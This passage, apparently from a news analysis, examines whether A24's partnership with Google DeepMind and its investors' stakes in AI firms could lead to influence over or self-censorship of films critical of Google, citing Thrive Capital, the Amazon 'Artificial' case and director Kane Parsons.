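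Thrive Capital had a clearer interest, as an investor in both A24 and OpenAI. Nobody has reported that Thrive or its founder, Josh Kushner, had any part in A24's decision. Netflix, Focus Features and Clockwork, a Warner Bros. label, also turned the film down, and A24 may have thought it would not sell enough tickets. Still, the case shows that the size of Google's stake is not the only concern, because A24 now has investors with money in several of the companies a filmmaker might want to criticise, and Thrive has a seat on its board.

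Google could gain a kind of influence that an ordinary investor lacks. If a director used DeepMind's tools to storyboard a film about Google's treatment of its workers, the script would pass through software run by Google, possibly more than a year before release. DeepMind's staff might never read it, but the director could not be sure of that without knowing who has access to the files, and a source who had spoken to the filmmakers in confidence would have good reason to worry. The simplest solution is to keep such a film off Google's systems, which the nonexclusive agreement allows. A24 could make that a rule for any project about Google or its competitors.

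Self-censorship would be harder to prevent. An A24 executive might turn down a script about Google to avoid an awkward conversation with DeepMind, even if no one at Google had asked. Outsiders could not tell that rejection from the many A24 makes every year for ordinary reasons. The studio's need for good directors offers some protection. After Amazon dropped *Artificial*, a talent manager told TheWrap that people would "think twice" about taking projects to Amazon MGM, and A24 depends more than Amazon does on its reputation with filmmakers.

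Kane Parsons may provide a better test of whether the partnership leaves A24 free to criticise its partner's business. If he follows up his interest in AI imagery with a film as critical of the technology as he was in his June interview, A24 will have to decide whether to finance and promote it while its staff work beside DeepMind's researchers. Releasing the film would be good evidence that A24 has that freedom. A refusal would be much harder to interpret, since films fall through for many reasons, but Parsons is now well enough known to take the idea elsewhere and explain why.
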